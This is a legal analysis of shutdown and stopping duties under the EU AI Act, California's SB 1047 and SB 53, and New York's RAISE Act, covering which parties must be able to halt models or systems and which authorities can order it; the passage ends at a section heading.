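# Who decides to stop an AI model under the EU AI Act, California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act

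## The laws, the parties they name and the legal words for stopping

The European Union, California and New York have each written laws that bear on halting an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The laws differ on who must be able to halt a model, who must halt it, and which public body can order someone else to. If a model with millions of users turns out to be dangerous, the party that has to switch it off could be the company that trained it, a company that sells a product built on it, an organisation that uses the product, or the data centre that runs it. It is also possible that nobody has to until a regulator or a court intervenes. Who has to act depends on which law applies, whether the danger lies in the model or in one product, and the date, because several of the relevant rules do not yet apply.

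### The four laws

The European Union's *EU AI Act* (2024), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the broadest of these laws. It regulates AI systems mainly by their use and puts most of its duties on high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is covered by the laws in Annex I and needs a third-party conformity assessment (Article 6(1)). It is also high-risk if it has one of the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, with exceptions for minor tasks (Article 6(2) and (3)). No computing or revenue threshold applies to systems. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Article 51 presumes that such a model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The European Commission can also designate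 a model below that threshold as having systemic risk. The Act binds companies anywhere in the world that place models or systems on the EU market. It does not cover exclusively military or national security uses or, under Article 2(8), research and development before a model or system goes on the market.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the EU AI Act. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems and gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sole authority over certain systems built on those models.

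The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have bound developers of very large models, meaning anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, at market prices for cloud computing. Anyone who fine-tuned (further trained) such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, for more than $10 million, would also have counted as a developer. The bill would have bound companies that run large computing clusters as well. Both houses passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected mainly to how the bill selected models. He wrote that small, specialised models might prove as dangerous as expensive ones, and that the bill took no account of whether anyone used a system in a high-risk setting. He did not mention the shutdown provisions.

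Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a successor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). SB 53 still selects models by computing power, despite his earlier objection to that approach. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. It drops the cost test and adds a revenue test for developers. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. Only large frontier developers, those whose revenue together with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework describes how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1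 billion in property. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) made the changes and has the same thresholds as SB 53, 10²⁶ operations and $500 million. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York (§1425), and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities (§1426). The codified text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027.

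Because the thresholds differ, a general-purpose model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is presumed to be a systemic-risk model in the EU but is not covered by SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Revenue also matters. A start-up with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue of $100 million must report incidents under SB 53, but it does not need a frontier AI framework and so does not need written rules about when to stop. SB 1047 had no revenue test and would have bound the same start-up in full if the training cost more than $100 million.

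### Who is who in the supply chain

Suppose a laboratory, which rents its computers from a cloud company, trains a general-purpose model and sells access to it over the internet. A software firm connects the model to a database of CVs and sells the result as a recruitment tool, which a supermarket chain uses to rank applicants.

The laboratory makes a model, which is the trained component. The software firm builds a system by adding an interface, data and instructions that make the model usable by a personnel department. If the software firm disables its system, the supermarket loses the tool, but the model keeps running in every other product that uses it. If the laboratory cuts off the model, all of those products fail at once, including the harmless ones, unless their makers can switch to another model.

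Under the EU AI Act, the laboratory is the provider of a general-purpose AI model because it developed the model and placed it on the market under its own name (Article 3(3)). The software firm is the provider of a high-risk AI system and also a "downstream provider", the Act's term for whoever integrates a model into a system (Article 3(68)). The supermarket chain is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority for a professional purpose (Article 3(4)). One company can hold several roles. If the laboratory also offers its own chatbot, it is the provider of both the model and the system.

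A deployer can also become a provider. Suppose the supermarket chain sets up a general chatbot to rank its applicants instead of buying the recruitment tool. This probably changes the chatbot's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. If so, the supermarket becomes the provider under Article 25(1)(c), and the chatbot's maker is no longer the provider of that specific system under Article 25(2). The maker must still supply information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The supermarket would therefore have a provider's duty to withdraw or disable the system, even though it has no control over the underlying model.

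The American laws name fewer parties. A frontier developer under SB 53 is a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train it (§22757.11(h)). In the example, only the laboratory can qualify, and the software firm and the supermarket have no role. The statute also does not distinguish between a model and a system. The California Legislature defined an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system" (§22757.11(b)), and New York copied the wording.

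"Deploy" has a different meaning in the American laws than in the EU's. In California and New York, to deploy a frontier model is to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, so the laboratory is the one that deploys it. In the EU, the deployer is the business or other body that uses the AI system, such as a supermarket.

Of the four texts, only SB 1047 includes cloud hosts as a party. It placed duties on any person who operates a "computing cluster", with networking above 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second (§22602(d)). Such a cluster could in theory complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days. The other three laws do not define a cloud host, though under the EU Act a cloud company could count as a supplier of services to a high-risk system. Article 25(4)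 requires such suppliers to agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply.

In each EU member state, a market surveillance authority enforces the rules on AI systems, the same kind of body that polices other products. The Commission, through the AI Office, enforces the rules on general-purpose models. In California, the Attorney General brings civil actions under SB 53, and the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports. In New York, the Attorney General also brings civil actions, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services receives incident reports and may write further rules.

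### The acts of stopping

The AI Act takes its main terms for stopping a system from EU product law. Withdrawal, defined in Article 3(17), is any measure meant to keep a system that is still in the supply chain from becoming available on the market. It does not affect existing users. Recall, defined in Article 3(16), applies to systems that deployers already have, and covers returning the system to the provider, taking it out of service, or disabling its use. Software that runs on the provider's own servers can't be returned, so recalling it would in practice mean disabling it.

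The EU AI Act does not define disabling separately. Article 3(16) includes it as a form of recall, yet Article 20(1) lists it beside withdrawal and recall as a separate option for providers. The lists for distributors (Article 24(4)) and for orders by authorities (Article 79(2)) omit it. This probably changes little, since a recall can consist of disabling the system.

Restricting a system means doing something short of removing it, though the EU Act does not define "restrict" either. Article 79(5) allows an authority to "prohibit or restrict" a system's availability on its national market, and limiting it to certain customers or uses would seem to count as a restriction. Under Article 26(5), the deployer suspends its own use of a system. The supermarket stops ranking applicants with the tool, while other customers continue to use it. The article does not say how long the suspension lasts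 or what conditions would end it. When a court or other competent authority refuses the police permission for certain uses of biometric identification, the use "shall be stopped with immediate effect" (Articles 5(3) and 26(10)).

The EU definitions of withdrawal and recall cover only AI systems. The European Union's 2026 amendment rewrote one definition in Article 3 and added two, but none of these concerns withdrawal or recall. Article 93(1)(c) nevertheless allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict the market availability of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it. The meaning of restricting supply is reasonably clear, because the definition of "making available on the market" in Article 3(10) includes general-purpose models, but nothing defines what it means to recall a model. The AI Act does not supply a definition through general product law either, because Article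 74(1)(b) extends the EU's market surveillance regulation, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, to AI systems but not to models.

By analogy, the obvious reading is that recalling a model means disabling its use by those who already have it. If the model runs on the provider's servers, the provider can do that by cutting off access. But if the provider has published the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work), others can run their own copies without the provider's help. It is unclear what a provider would have to do to recall such a model, beyond ending its own distribution and asking people to delete their copies.

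SB 1047 had a term made for models, "full shutdown", which it defined as the cessation of operation of three things: the training of a covered model, a covered model that a developer controls, and all derivatives that the developer controls (§22602(k)). Derivatives included unmodified copies, certain fine-tuned versions and copies combined with other software. The bill did not define "controlled", but on an ordinary reading a full shutdown did not cover a copy that a stranger had downloaded and ran on private machines. A full shutdown covered training, which withdrawal and recall do not, because both concern supply to a market or to users.

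SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not define any act of stopping. Their closest terms are "mitigations" and "responding to critical safety incidents", and a developer could meet either description without switching anything off.

### Four kinds of rule

The provisions on stopping do different jobs, and it helps to sort them by what they demand and of whom.

1. A rule can require a stopping capability: the technical and organisational means to halt a model, whether or not anyone has to use them. SB 1047 would have required developers to have this before training began (§22603(a)(2)).
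2. A duty to stop obliges a company to halt a model or system once a stated condition holds. Under Article 26(5) of the AI Act, a deployer must suspend use if it has reason to consider that the system may present a risk even when people follow the instructions.
3. A law can make the developer write its own rule and then hold the developer to it. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to comply with the framework it has published (§22757.12(a)), but leaves it to the developer whether that framework ever calls for a halt.
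4. A power to order a stop allows an authority or a court to make a company act. Under Article 79(2) of the AI Act, a market surveillance authority that finds a risky system in breach of the Act must require corrective action, which can include withdrawal or recall.

One statute can combine these. SB 1047 paired its required capability with a self-written rule, since the developer also had to describe the conditions under which it would carry out a full shutdown (§22603(a)(3)(H)). The distinction still matters because one can exist without the others. A company may be able to shut down its model but have no legal obligation to do so, or an authority may order a halt that the company cannot carry out because copies of the model are on other people's machines.

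### What applies in December 2026

| Rule | Date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Veto on 29 September 2024 | Never became law |
| EU AI Act: prohibited practices (Article 5) | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for new bans on systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material | In force |
| EU AI Act: duties on providers of general-purpose models (Chapter V) | 2 August 2025 | In force |
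| SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | In force |
| EU AI Act: Commission's enforcement powers over models (Articles 88 to 94) | 2 August 2026 | In force |
| EU AI Act: authorities' powers over systems (Articles 74 to 83) | 2 August 2026 | In force |
| RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Signed, not yet in force |
| EU AI Act: high-risk duties, Annex III uses | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | Not yet in force |
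| EU AI Act: high-risk duties, Annex I products | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | Not yet in force |

The bottom two rows contain the EU's strongest duties on companies. The EU postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, and Section 3 contains Articles 20, 24 and 26. So the provider's duty to withdraw, disable or recall a non-conforming high-risk system does not yet apply, and neither does the deployer's duty to suspend use. The reasons stated in the amending regulation are late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III uses would have begun.

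Public authorities' powers over AI systems have therefore taken effect before the main duties on private parties. For example, a market surveillance authority can already act against a prohibited practice, but it cannot yet base an order on a recruitment tool's failure to meet the high-risk requirements, because those requirements do not bind the tool's provider until December 2027.

Even then, the high-risk rules will not cover many systems. Under Article 111(2), they apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit was on the market before that date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt while the design stays the same (recital 39 of the amending regulation). If the software firm sells its first recruitment tool in November 2027 and does not change the design, it can keep selling that tool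 to supermarkets and never have a duty to recall it. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

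## The duty to be able to stop: SB 1047's full shutdown and the EU's stop button

Of the four measures, only SB 1047 and the EU AI Act expressly require that someone be able to halt an AI model or system. SB 1047 would have placed this duty on the company that trains the model and on the operator of any large data centre it rents. The EU places it on the maker of a high-risk system. Neither requirement binds anyone in December 2026, because SB 1047 never became law and Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires the stop button, was postponed along with other high-risk duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

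### What the developer had to be able to stop

The main clause of the enrolled bill, the version that both houses passed, required a developer to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before beginning to train a covered model (§22603(a)(2)(A)). The California Legislature did not define "promptly" or prescribe a method. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide apparently written by the bill's supporters, confirms that developers could choose their own. For a model on the developer's own servers, revoking customers' access and stopping the software that runs the model might have been enough. The developer also needed a way to halt the training run, because a full shutdown under §22602(k) includes training. Since this mechanism had to be in place before training began, it would exist before anyone had tested what the model could do.

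A full shutdown under SB 1047 covered only models and derivatives that the developer controlled, and some commercial arrangements make control hard to judge. A developer might license its weights to a cloud company that runs the model for its own customers. The developer may have a contractual right to end the licence, but the cloud company's engineers operate the machines. The bill left open whether that right amounts to control.

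The definition of a derivative also probably contains a drafting error. Under §22602(f)(3), a fine-tuned copy is a derivative if the fine-tuning took no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes a copy that the developer itself fine-tuned for $1 million. The draft text in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), has no cost condition in this provision, so the condition was added later. A court could probably have closed the gap by treating such a copy as a covered model in its own right, or as a copy combined with other software, which is a derivative under §22602(f)(4). Section 7 of the bill required courts to construe the act liberally.

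A developer carrying out a full shutdown would have had to consider, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure (§22603(a)(2)(B)). The bill defined this as assets, systems and networks whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, public health or safety in California. If an electricity company had built its control software on the model, an abrupt halt could itself do harm. The clause mentions "particular covered model derivatives", which suggests that a developer could have shut down in stages and left the electricity company's copy running longest. But the clause applies only once the developer is already shutting down, and it does not forbid a disruptive shutdown or set out how to weigh the disruption against the danger from the model.

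### The conditions in the developer's protocol

Before training, the developer also had to write a safety and security protocol that described in detail "the conditions under which a developer would enact a full shutdown" (§22603(a)(3)(H)). The developer chose those conditions but was then bound by them, because §22603(a)(4) required it to implement the protocol as written and make senior staff responsible for compliance. For example, a developer whose protocol promised a full shutdown within an hour of a confirmed theft of its weights would have broken the law if it kept the model running for a week.

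A vaguer promise, such as to shut down whenever the chief executive considered it necessary, would have bound the developer much less. It would arguably have failed §22603(a)(3)(B), which required the protocol to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to check compliance. But no official had to approve the protocol, so nobody would have settled whether it met that standard before training began. The Attorney General received a redacted copy and could ask for the full one. From 2026 an independent auditor would have examined the developer's compliance every year.

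The developer could also change its conditions. It had to describe its procedure for doing so in the protocol and publish any material change within 30 days. No clause stopped a developer from relaxing a condition it was about to meet. The main restraint was the risk of losing a later lawsuit. Under section 22606(b), the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of similar companies were all relevant to whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

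### The data centre's own switch

SB 1047 required a separate shutdown capability from anyone who operated a computing cluster. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator needed written policies and procedures for implementing the capability to promptly shut down "any resources being used to train or operate models under the customer's control" (§22604(a)(6)).

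Because this clause concerns computers, it would have reached some models that the developer's shutdown duty did not. Suppose a company downloaded another firm's open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) and rented a very large cluster to fine-tune it. The cluster's operator would have needed a means of stopping that copy, but the original developer would not. The clause would also have applied to models too small to count as "covered models" if the customer used enough computing power. It would not have covered someone who ran the downloaded model on a few rented servers. It also appears not to apply to a laboratory that owns its data centre, since the laboratory is not its own customer.

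The operator did not have to write down conditions for a shutdown or monitor what a customer's model was doing. It would therefore have needed a right in its contract to cut off a paying customer. An operator that failed to build the shutdown capability faced a penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, capped at $10 million for related violations (§22606(a)(3)).

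### Whether anything in the bill required a shutdown

None of these clauses specifies when a full shutdown must happen or names an official who may order one directly. The bill would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve regulations and guidance written by the Government Operations Agency, but neither body could have ordered a company to stop. The Governor would have had a role in appointments and could have received whistleblowers' complaints from the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner.

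Two other provisions come closer to a duty to stop. The more important, §22603(c), barred a developer from using a covered model or derivative, or making one available to the public, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage.

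The ban probably still applied after a model's release. Section 22603(b) lists what a developer must do "before" using a model or making it available, but the ban in §22603(c) has no such limit. Earlier drafts told developers to "refrain from initiating" commercial or public use. In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a flat prohibition instead, because it worried that "refrain" arguably asked developers only to try their best. The new wording also dropped "initiating". On this reading, if a model's risk became unreasonable six months after its release, the developer would have had to stop offering it.

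SB 1047 therefore contained a duty to stop, but it was narrower than a duty to carry out a full shutdown. The bill banned developers from using or offering a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The ban exempted use exclusively related to training, reasonable evaluation or compliance with state or federal law. A developer could withdraw a dangerous model from its customers and go on training it, although it still had to take reasonable care to keep the model from posing unreasonable risks (§22603(a)(8)). It could also keep serving customers if a new filter or tighter access rules made the risk reasonable again. The bill did not define an unreasonable risk, and the developer would have been the first to judge whether one existed.

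The other provision is §22606, which would have let the Attorney General sue over any violation and ask for an injunction, damages or "any other relief that the court deems appropriate". A judge could presumably have ordered a developer to take a model offline, or even to carry out a full shutdown. But the Attorney General would first have had to allege a violation, such as breaching the ban, departing from the protocol or lacking a shutdown mechanism.

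The bill's heaviest penalties would have applied only if a violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. A court could then have fined the developer up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones. For a training run that cost $200 million at market prices, the limits would have been $20 million and $60 million. The bill set no such condition for an injunction. If the Attorney General had discovered that a developer had no way to shut down its model, and nothing had yet gone wrong, a court could have ordered the developer to build one but probably could not have imposed the percentage fine.

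The Attorney General might also have learned of a danger late. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, which the bill defined as an event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm through, for example, stolen weights, a critical failure of controls or a model's autonomous behaviour. An alarming result in the developer's own tests does not clearly fit that definition. The Attorney General might have heard of such a result from a whistleblower or through the annual statement of compliance, but until then the developer would have decided alone whether to shut the model down.

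### Why a capability does not settle who decides

The ability to stop a model has some value even without a trigger, meaning a condition that obliges someone to use it. A company with this ability cannot claim that it has no way to stop the model, and a court order is more useful against a company that can carry it out. But §22603(a)(2) only requires the developer to be able to shut the model down and does not specify who must decide to do so, so a developer could comply fully without ever shutting anything down.

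That gap matters because stopping a model hurts the company that does it. The developer loses revenue and its customers' products fail, while much of the benefit goes to people who never learn they were in danger. The committee's analysis opens with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who wrote that these companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The cluster operator also has a switch, but it knows little about the model and would be cutting off a large customer. The developer and the operator could therefore each reasonably wait for the other to act.

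There is still a case for leaving the trigger out of the statute. In 2024 the Legislature could hardly list the circumstances that would justify shutting down models nobody had built yet. A crude trigger might have forced a company to cut off hospitals over a minor fault. Developers know their models better than legislators do and can revise a protocol faster than a legislature can amend a law. This seems a fair argument for dangers a developer can foresee and describe, but it is weaker in an emergency the protocol does not cover. The developer would then have only the ban on unreasonable risk to go by, and would have to interpret it for itself, probably within hours and with a lot of money at stake.

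### How the wording changed

The California Legislature amended SB 1047 ten times between March and August 2024, narrowing the definition of a full shutdown. Lawyers and legislative staff called the shutdown capability a "kill switch" from the start. The phrase is in the title of the law firm Benesch's February client alert, *California Senator Scott Wiener Introduced New Bill that Would Require a Kill* (2024), and in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March version, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

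| Text | What a full shutdown would stop | Whose copies |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2024 | A covered model with "all copies and derivative models" | Those in the custody, control or possession of "a person", including on rented computers |
| 5 June 2024 | The same | Those held by the original developer or a cluster operator, except under licences that the licensor grants to anyone without negotiation |
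| Committee draft, 18 June 2024 | "Any of" training, a covered model and its derivatives | Derivatives that the developer controls; no limit stated for the covered model itself |
| Enrolled bill | "All of" training, the covered model and its derivatives | Only those that the developer controls |

In the April text, the California Legislature did not specify which "person" it meant. A court might have read the word as the developer or as anyone who had downloaded a copy. In the June committee draft, a full shutdown meant stopping "any of" three things, so a developer could arguably comply by being able to stop just one. The enrolled text fixed this by using "all of", and it applied the control test to the model as well as to its derivatives.

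The April text also came closer to containing triggers for a shutdown. A protocol had to describe the conditions that "would require the execution of a full shutdown", a stronger phrase than the final "would enact". Cluster operators had to be able to shut down "in the event of an emergency", which the bill did not define. One clause did specify when a developer should stop operating a model. It applied to developers that had claimed, wrongly but in good faith, the April text's exemption for models they could show to be harmless. They escaped liability if they reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until they met the ordinary requirements. The clause disappeared along with the exemption, which the committee proposed to remove because developers would have had to assess a model before it existed.

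Public officials also lost some of their explicit roles. In the April text, a new Frontier Model Division would have issued guidance on which AI events were likely to amount to a state of emergency and what the Governor could order in response. The text also expressly allowed a court to order the full shutdown of a model or the deletion of its weights. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) still found the guidance and both remedies in the version of 3 July, but the enrolled bill contains none of them. The courts' power grew in one respect, because the enrolled bill dropped the April text's requirement that injunctions respond to harm or an imminent threat. The clause on critical infrastructure was added after the committee's June draft.

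### The objection about open-weight models

The shutdown clause worried developers who publish their models' weights, because they cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. They could build a remote switch into the model's software, but a user with the weights could run them with different software. If the law required a developer to be able to stop every copy, it would in effect have made publishing a covered model's weights illegal. The California Chamber of Commerce made this objection in comments quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It argued that developers "must build 'full shutdown' capabilities into their models" and might be liable for uses they could not control. It thought the licence exception of 5 June was hard to interpret and did not go far enough, and that liability should rest with the user who intends the harm.

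The committee replied that developers needed shutdown capabilities only for models "they themselves control", and that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". It said its amendments let a developer build the capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model, instead of into the model. At the time, its draft did not yet limit "a covered model" to models under the developer's control, but the enrolled text did. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* reasonably concludes that copies of released weights in other people's hands fall outside the shutdown requirement.

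That reply answers the objection to the shutdown clause, but other clauses still discouraged open release. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent derivatives, including those outside their control, from causing critical harm (§22603(b)(3)). The ban in §22603(c) also covered the risk from derivatives. The protocol had to explain how the developer's tests dealt with later modifications, which could include someone removing the safeguards. A developer that publishes weights gives up the chance to correct a mistake, and a careful one would have had to consider this when deciding whether the risk of release was reasonable. So the bill did not forbid open-weight models, but it could have made the most capable ones harder to release lawfully. Under the narrower definition, only large cluster operators had to be able to stop a copy outside the developer's control.

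Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill because they were concerned about innovation, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, told reporters in August that it was "reasonable" and "light-touch" (Fortune, 2024).

### The reasons for the veto

In his veto message, Newsom mentioned neither open-weight models nor the shutdown provisions. He warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models might create "a false sense of security" about how well the technology was under control. This criticism applies to the shutdown clause, because a specialised biology model that cost $20 million to train might be very dangerous, and SB 1047 would not have required its developer to be able to shut it down. But that is a reason to require the capability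 from more developers, and Newsom did not discuss whether developers of the largest models should have it.

He also complained that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. The same criticism applies to a full shutdown, which stops a model from helping with homework as well as with weapons. The bill allowed developers to stop one dangerous function and leave the rest running, but it did not require them to be able to do so.

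Newsom still agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he thought a California-only law might be justified if it rested on evidence. After the veto he convened a working group to design a framework for frontier models, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the successor bill.

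### The EU's stop button

The EU AI Act selects systems mainly by their use, which is close to what Newsom wanted. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under Article 14(4)(e), the provider must supply the system so that the human overseer can intervene in its operation or interrupt it through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The requirement applies "as appropriate and proportionate", so it may mean an emergency control on an industrial machine and a simple cancel command in office software.

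The provider is responsible for this control but does not always have to build it. Under Article 14(3), the provider can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. The deployer then chooses who holds the control, and Article 26(2) requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In the recruitment example, the software firm designs the stop procedure and the supermarket chain assigns it to someone in its personnel department. If that person needs a director's permission to interrupt the tool, the supermarket chain has arguably not given them enough authority.

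If the personnel manager notices that the tool is rejecting every applicant over 50 and presses the button, only the supermarket's ranking stops. The tool and the model keep running elsewhere, because Article 14 applies to a high-risk AI system in use. The software firm can build a switch for its own product, but it cannot shut down a model on the laboratory's servers. It also would not be sensible to let a personnel manager at one supermarket cut off a model that millions of people use.

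The EU AI Act has no equivalent of Article 14 for general-purpose models. Articles 53 and 55 require providers to document these models and, for those with systemic risk, to evaluate them, mitigate risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity, but they do not expressly require the ability to stop a model. If the laboratory sold its own high-risk system, it would need a stop procedure for that system, but not for the model. SB 1047, by contrast, required the ability to shut down the model but gave the people who use a product no control of their own.

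Stopping a system can also be dangerous. SB 1047 left the developer to consider disruption when carrying out a shutdown, whereas the AI Act requires the system to be designed to halt safely. If software controls the valves in a water network, for example, a safe halt might mean that the valves hold their positions while a human operator takes over. This design could also help if the laboratory cut off the underlying model, provided the software firm had planned for that.

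Article 14 does not specify when the overseer must press the button. Article 26(5) sets a condition under which the deployer must suspend use. That duty falls on the deployer as an organisation, so the supermarket would have to act even if the manager with the button did not.

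## Duties on providers and deployers of high-risk systems in the EU

The stop button in Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives someone the means to halt a high-risk AI system, and Articles 20 and 26 add duties to do so. Article 20 binds the provider, which can often stop a system for every customer, and Article 26 binds the deployer, which can stop only its own use. Neither article applies yet, and the European Union did not change their wording when it amended the Act in 2026.

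### The provider's duty under Article 20

A provider must act under Article 20(1) when it considers, or has "reason to consider", that a high-risk system it has supplied does not conform to the Act. "Reason to consider" looks like an objective test. If the complaints and test results in a provider's files would make a competent company suspect a breach, the duty applies even if nobody at the provider has drawn that conclusion. The duty also applies without proof. The European Commission's online copy of the provision, *Article 20*, summarises the condition as suspecting or confirming non-compliance.

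A breach need not be dangerous. A recruitment tool fails to conform if it is less accurate than its instructions state, but also if it merely lacks the CE marking that high-risk systems must carry. Either way, the provider must immediately take corrective action to do one of four things:

1. bring the system into conformity, by repairing the software or the paperwork;
2. withdraw it, so that no new customers receive it;
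3. disable it;
4. recall it from the deployers that already have it.

A repair might not interrupt the service, and a withdrawal leaves existing users with the system. A provider with a dangerous system would therefore usually have to disable or recall it and also stop selling it.

The provider chooses among the four measures without needing the agreement of its customers or an authority, though an authority can later order a stronger measure. The choice must be made "as appropriate", which presumably means that the response must fit the fault. Recalling a tool over a missing label would be excessive, and only ending new sales of a tool that rejects every applicant over 50 would be inadequate. Many faults are less clear-cut. If a tool slightly underrates foreign diplomas and the repair will take a week, one honest provider might disable it for that week and another might leave it running.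 In late 2025, the European Commission was preparing guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers, which could narrow the range of acceptable responses. The Act requires guidelines on Articles 25 and 26 but not on Article 20 (Article 96(1)(a)).

The word "immediately" is also open to interpretation. Article 20 requires the provider to act immediately but does not require the system to conform immediately, so a provider could start a three-month repair at once, keep the faulty system running, and argue that it has complied. That seems acceptable for a gap in the documentation, but it is hard to defend for a fault that endangers people, because the "necessary" action would then surely include disabling the system until the repair is ready.

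The provider must also tell its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers, the importers and its authorised representative (the agent in the EU that a foreign provider appoints). Under Article 20(1), a provider that discovers a harmless breach can correct it without telling any regulator, although the Commission's summary gives the impression that authorities hear of every such case.

Article 20(2) imposes a separate duty when a provider becomes aware that its system "presents a risk". Under Article 79(1), which takes its definition from EU product law, a system presents a risk if it could harm health, safety or fundamental rights "to a degree which goes beyond that considered reasonable and acceptable" for its purpose and foreseeable use. An occasional mistake by a medical tool is not enough. The provider must then immediately investigate the causes, together with the deployer if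 a deployer reported the risk. It must also inform the market surveillance authority and any notified body (an independent certifier) that certified the system.

Article 20(2) requires the provider to investigate and report a dangerous system but not to stop it. Read alone, it would let a dangerous system that met every requirement keep running. This gap is probably small, because Article 9 requires providers to reduce the remaining risks of a high-risk system to an acceptable level. An unacceptably dangerous system will therefore usually breach the Act and fall under Article 20(1) too. The drafters seem to have assumed this, since the notice to the authority must describe "the nature of the non-compliance".

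### The deployer's duty under Article 26

A deployer must first have people who can notice a problem. Article 26(2) requires it to appoint overseers with skills, authority and "the necessary support", and Article 26(3) lets it decide how to organise their work. A hospital could appoint one senior nurse per shift or a central team, but a nurse who has to check 200 recommendations an hour arguably lacks the necessary support.

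Under Article 26(5), the deployer must monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions and pass on relevant information to the provider. The deployer must suspend use if it has reason to consider that using the system according to the instructions "may result in that AI system presenting a risk" (European Commission, *Article 26*). "Risk" has the same technical meaning as in Article 20(2).

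Article 26(5) sets a low threshold for suspending a system, since a possible risk is enough and the deployer does not have to know the cause or identify a breach of the Act. Because the test is risk, a deployer can keep using a system that breaches the Act without presenting one. The duty covers only risks that arise when the system is used according to its instructions. If a tool is dangerous only because staff ignore the instructions, Article 26(5) does not require the deployer to suspend it, but Article 26(1) requires the deployer to take measures to ensure that staff follow them.

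If there is a risk, the deployer must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority "without undue delay", in any order. After a serious incident, such as a death, it must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

Grammatically, "without undue delay" applies only to the warning, and the suspension has no stated deadline. A court would probably require the same speed for both, because it would be strange if a deployer had to report a danger faster than it had to stop it. A serious incident does not automatically require suspension, but it will nearly always give the deployer reason to suspect a risk.

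The exceptions are limited. Police forces do not have to hand over sensitive operational data. Banks and other financial institutions fulfil "the monitoring obligation" by following the governance rules of financial services law. That exception mentions only monitoring, so a bank whose credit-scoring tool presents a risk apparently still has to suspend it. Under Article 26(8), public authorities also must not use a high-risk system if they find that it has not been registered in the EU database as required.

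### Importers, distributors and companies that become providers

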